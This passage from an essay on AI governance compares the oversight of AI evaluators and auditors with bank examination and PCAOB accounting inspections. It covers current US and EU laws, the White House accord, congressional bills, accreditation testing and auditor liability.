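EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Apollo and METR could come close to repeating a test, because both will look for signs that OpenAI's training produced misaligned models. Their scopes and access differ, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either was wrong. But if they also examined the same training run separately and wrote down their conclusions before comparing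 them, readers would get the first measurement of how much two expert teams differ when judging the same AI developer.

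## Who sets the criteria and who checks the auditors

METR can study one of OpenAI's training runs because OpenAI agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner doesn't need the bank's agreement. Checklists and expert judgment are both much less useful if the company can end the audit whenever it likes, or if nobody checks the auditor's work.

### Legal powers and contracts

US bank regulators can question a bank's officers under oath and subpoena its records. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. An AI evaluator has only the powers that her contract gives her.

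| | Bank examiner | AI evaluator under a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A legal right | The developer's consent |
| If the company withholds evidence | Subpoenas and prosecution | The evaluator can usually say so in public |
| Effect of a bad verdict | Higher insurance costs, limits on expansion | Bad publicity |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | None |
| How the company can escape | By changing regulators, in some cases | By not renewing the contract |

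Banks have some protection. A bank with a national charter can apply for a state charter, which would give it a different regulator. Since 2010, the law has generally barred this while a bank is under a serious enforcement order. A bank can also appeal its rating, because Congress told the federal agencies in 1994 to set up an appeals process. Julie Hill, a law professor, found that banks seldom file these appeals and seldom win them.

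The US government also needs developers' consent to test their models. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes the tests more informative, but the agreements don't require them to.

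An evaluator's power affects which method she can use. If the only penalty is bad publicity, a verdict can rest on an expert's overall view. But when a verdict can keep a product off the market, the company will want to know the requirements in advance, and a judge will want reasons that don't depend on who carried out the audit. Giving AI auditors more power would therefore probably lead to more written criteria, whether or not the science is ready to support them. Banks have tolerated a composite rating that follows no formula, though they have complained about it for years.

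### What the current laws and commitments require

A law on audits can set the safety criteria itself or leave them to the developer or the auditor. Most current texts leave them largely to the developer.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the criteria | Rules about auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | No audit required, but the developer must describe how it uses third parties |
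| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly the developer | A new New York office will assess developers |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by a binding law | The code sets topics and steps, the developer sets thresholds | Outside evaluators must be independent and qualified |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | Each company must hire one, with no stated qualifications |
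| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | The government, at least for evaluators | Evaluators need a license |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026, under revision | Evaluators, then a court | Evaluators register and certify themselves |

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, then empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. Ziosi and colleagues hope this will generate evidence for better rules later. Cotra similarly argues for producing evidence before standards, although she would have independent scientists do more of the work. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that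 requirement.

Ziosi and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. New York put its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so AI developers may deal with staff who already know how to conduct examinations.

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess four named risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and normally to have independent outside evaluators test their models. They can skip the outside testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify its decision.

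The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It gives the European Commission powers closer to a bank examiner's right of entry than any other AI regulator has had. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

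The White House accord has no such power behind it. Six companies signed it on September 29, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

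In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could start a month before the standards exist. The auditor will also check only compliance, meaning whether the controls work, and not whether the company chose good enough controls. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

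Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, which nothing in the accord would prevent, a firm helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would suit her, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

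The government has its own criteria but had not published them by September. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his June executive order. If only the companies and officials can read the criteria, nobody else can tell whether a model met them.

### The bills before Congress

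The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a subtitle on transparency and independent verification. Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the big difference is that Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and would never let the Commerce Department set any.

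Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that such auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants chose and paid, are good evidence for his prediction.

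One argument against licensing is that whoever issues licenses can refuse them, and some White House officials already think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. An administration that disliked METR could keep it out of the market without giving a reason connected to its work. Licensing would also shrink an already small supply of evaluators, at least at first. But these are arguments for making the licensing body independent, and Anthropic's draft has no licensing body.

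The draft gives evaluators' judgment little legal weight. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim reports that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Most of the argument would be about whether the risk was "foreseeable" and "imminent", terms that are less precise than the numerical thresholds. A judge without technical training would find it hard to rely on an evaluator's impression of a model, so evaluators would have good reason to prefer tests with clear pass marks.

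Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only means of seeing inside the company. As leaked, the draft bill would override state laws on third-party evaluation without replacing them with federal standards. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the company would make clearer that states keep an important role in standards for independent evaluators.

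The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the government work on the criteria. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced it in February to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body that holds AI auditors accountable and can revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to the body's standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

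Before then, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review only weeks after Enron went bankrupt. AI evaluation is at a similar stage. Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard and fill in its checklist about their own work, and it doesn't cover whether their conclusions were sound. Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers, who are fierce competitors, review each other's models.

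The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some finished audits, mainly ones that look risky, and read the auditor's files. Auditing standards require those files to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work can understand what was done and why.

Suppose a bank's managers estimated that 2 percent of its loans would go bad, and the auditor accepted the figure. The PCAOB inspector checks how the auditor tested the figure, such as by comparing it with past losses or questioning the assumptions behind it, not whether 2 percent was right. If the file shows only that the auditor asked the managers, she records a deficiency, even if the estimate later proves accurate. The audit firm can respond before the PCAOB publishes its report.

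Inspecting audit files afterward lets auditors use their judgment while holding them accountable for it. This would suit AI audits well because an inspector could read evidence that a developer had redacted from the public report. For example, she could tell the public whether METR's unpublished evidence supported its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. She would be less likely to notice a danger that the evaluator never investigated, since the file might not mention it.

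Inspectors also have to decide how much evidence is enough, so their judgments may be noisy too. This noise would be easy to measure, because two inspectors can read the same file separately without involving the developer again.

### Have inspections improved financial audits?

The best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from comparing foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. For years, some foreign governments, including China's, didn't let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found, in a 2016 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and that their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed before inspections began,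 which makes it more likely that inspections caused the difference.

China stopped blocking PCAOB inspections in 2022. The PCAOB then inspected eight audits at two firms, one in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few to generalize from, and inspectors chose them partly because they were risky, but the result is consistent with Lamoreaux's finding.

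Inspections also drove out some weak auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms left the market in the years around the reform, and that these firms tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

However, in 2024 inspectors still judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent a year earlier. These figures overstate the rate across all audits, because inspectors pick audits where they expect problems. Clients also seem to learn little from the inspection reports. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies didn't leave audit firms with worse reports. One possible reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

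Auditors can game inspections as well. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG used leaks from current and former PCAOB employees to learn which audits the inspectors would review, and improved some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would face a greater risk of such leaks, because the field is so small that inspectors and evaluators would often be former colleagues.

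Unlike AI evaluators, the PCAOB gets its funding from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so no single company can cut that funding. Congress still can, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

### What accreditation could test

The simplest way to accredit AI auditors would be an exam on the standards. Exams are cheap and treat everyone alike, but they test only whether someone knows the rules, and they are easy to cheat on. Some KPMG auditors found a way to lower the pass mark on internal training tests and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid $100 million after dozens of its auditors cheated on the ethics part of their licensing exams.

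Medicine offers a better model. Reading Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, takes judgment, and the United States requires the people who do it to take a regular test of that judgment. They get two hours to read ten real slides whose diagnoses experts have already agreed on, and they need a score of 90 percent to pass.

AI auditors could take a similar test on models or monitoring systems with planted flaws. Ten cases wouldn't be enough, though. Suppose an auditor passes by getting at least nine right. One who is right 95 percent of the time would pass 91 percent of the time, but one who is right only 80 percent of the time would still pass 38 percent of the time:

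10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

With three attempts, the weaker auditor's chance of passing at least once would rise to 76 percent. Building enough realistic cases to tell the two auditors apart would be expensive, and the cases would become outdated as models changed.

An accreditor could also review an auditor's past work, as PCAOB inspectors do. This would assess real audits, including how the auditor chose what to investigate. It would be unfair to newcomers with no past work, so they could start with planted cases and a provisional license.

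Deciding whom to accredit is a separate problem. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one can't be audited. Few individuals could pass a test covering all those roles. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certification and specialty endorsements, so a team could combine one person licensed to assess computer security with another licensed to assess model training. Someone would still have to be responsible for the overall verdict, and the specialty exams wouldn't test the ability to reach one.

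### Does liability favor checklists?

If an audited model causes a disaster, the auditor may have to defend her work in court. Many people argue that this will push auditors toward checklists, whether or not checklists produce better audits. An auditor who completed all 200 items on an accepted form can show the jury the form, while one who relied on her own judgment has to explain why she spent three weeks on the monitoring system and never looked at the part that failed.

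Some evidence supports this. In experiments with mock juries, Kathryn Kadous and Molly Mercer found that a precise accounting standard could protect auditors whose clients had complied with it. When the standard was vague, jurors paid more attention to what other companies in the industry did. Inspections can have a similar effect to lawsuits. Audit partners interviewed by Kimberly Westermann, Jeffrey Cohen and Greg Trompeter described PCAOB inspections as something like being on trial, and people naturally prepare for a trial by documenting whatever the other side will ask about.

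Completing a checklist does not fully protect an auditor from liability. In *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 criminal case, eight leading accountants testified that the defendants had followed accepted practice. The appeals court still upheld the convictions, because the jury could consider whether the accounts as a whole were misleading. A completed checklist can also be used as evidence against the auditor. If she ticked "yes" for an item on whether anyone had disabled a monitor, and then did not follow up, the form is proof that she knew about it.

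It is also unclear who could sue an AI auditor. American courts have often been reluctant to let people sue an accountant for careless work if they had no contract with the accountant, though the rules vary by state and are different for fraud. A developer could sue its own auditor, but would rarely complain that the audit was too lenient. So for now an auditor may worry more about losing access than about being sued.

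Lawmakers could make auditors more or less willing to investigate surprises. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. The effect would depend on what counts as best practice. If it meant completing a standard list of tests, auditors would do those tests and little else. It would be better to require auditors to cover specified topics, follow up anything alarming and record their reasons for stopping. They would then be safer in court if they investigated a surprise than if they ignored it.
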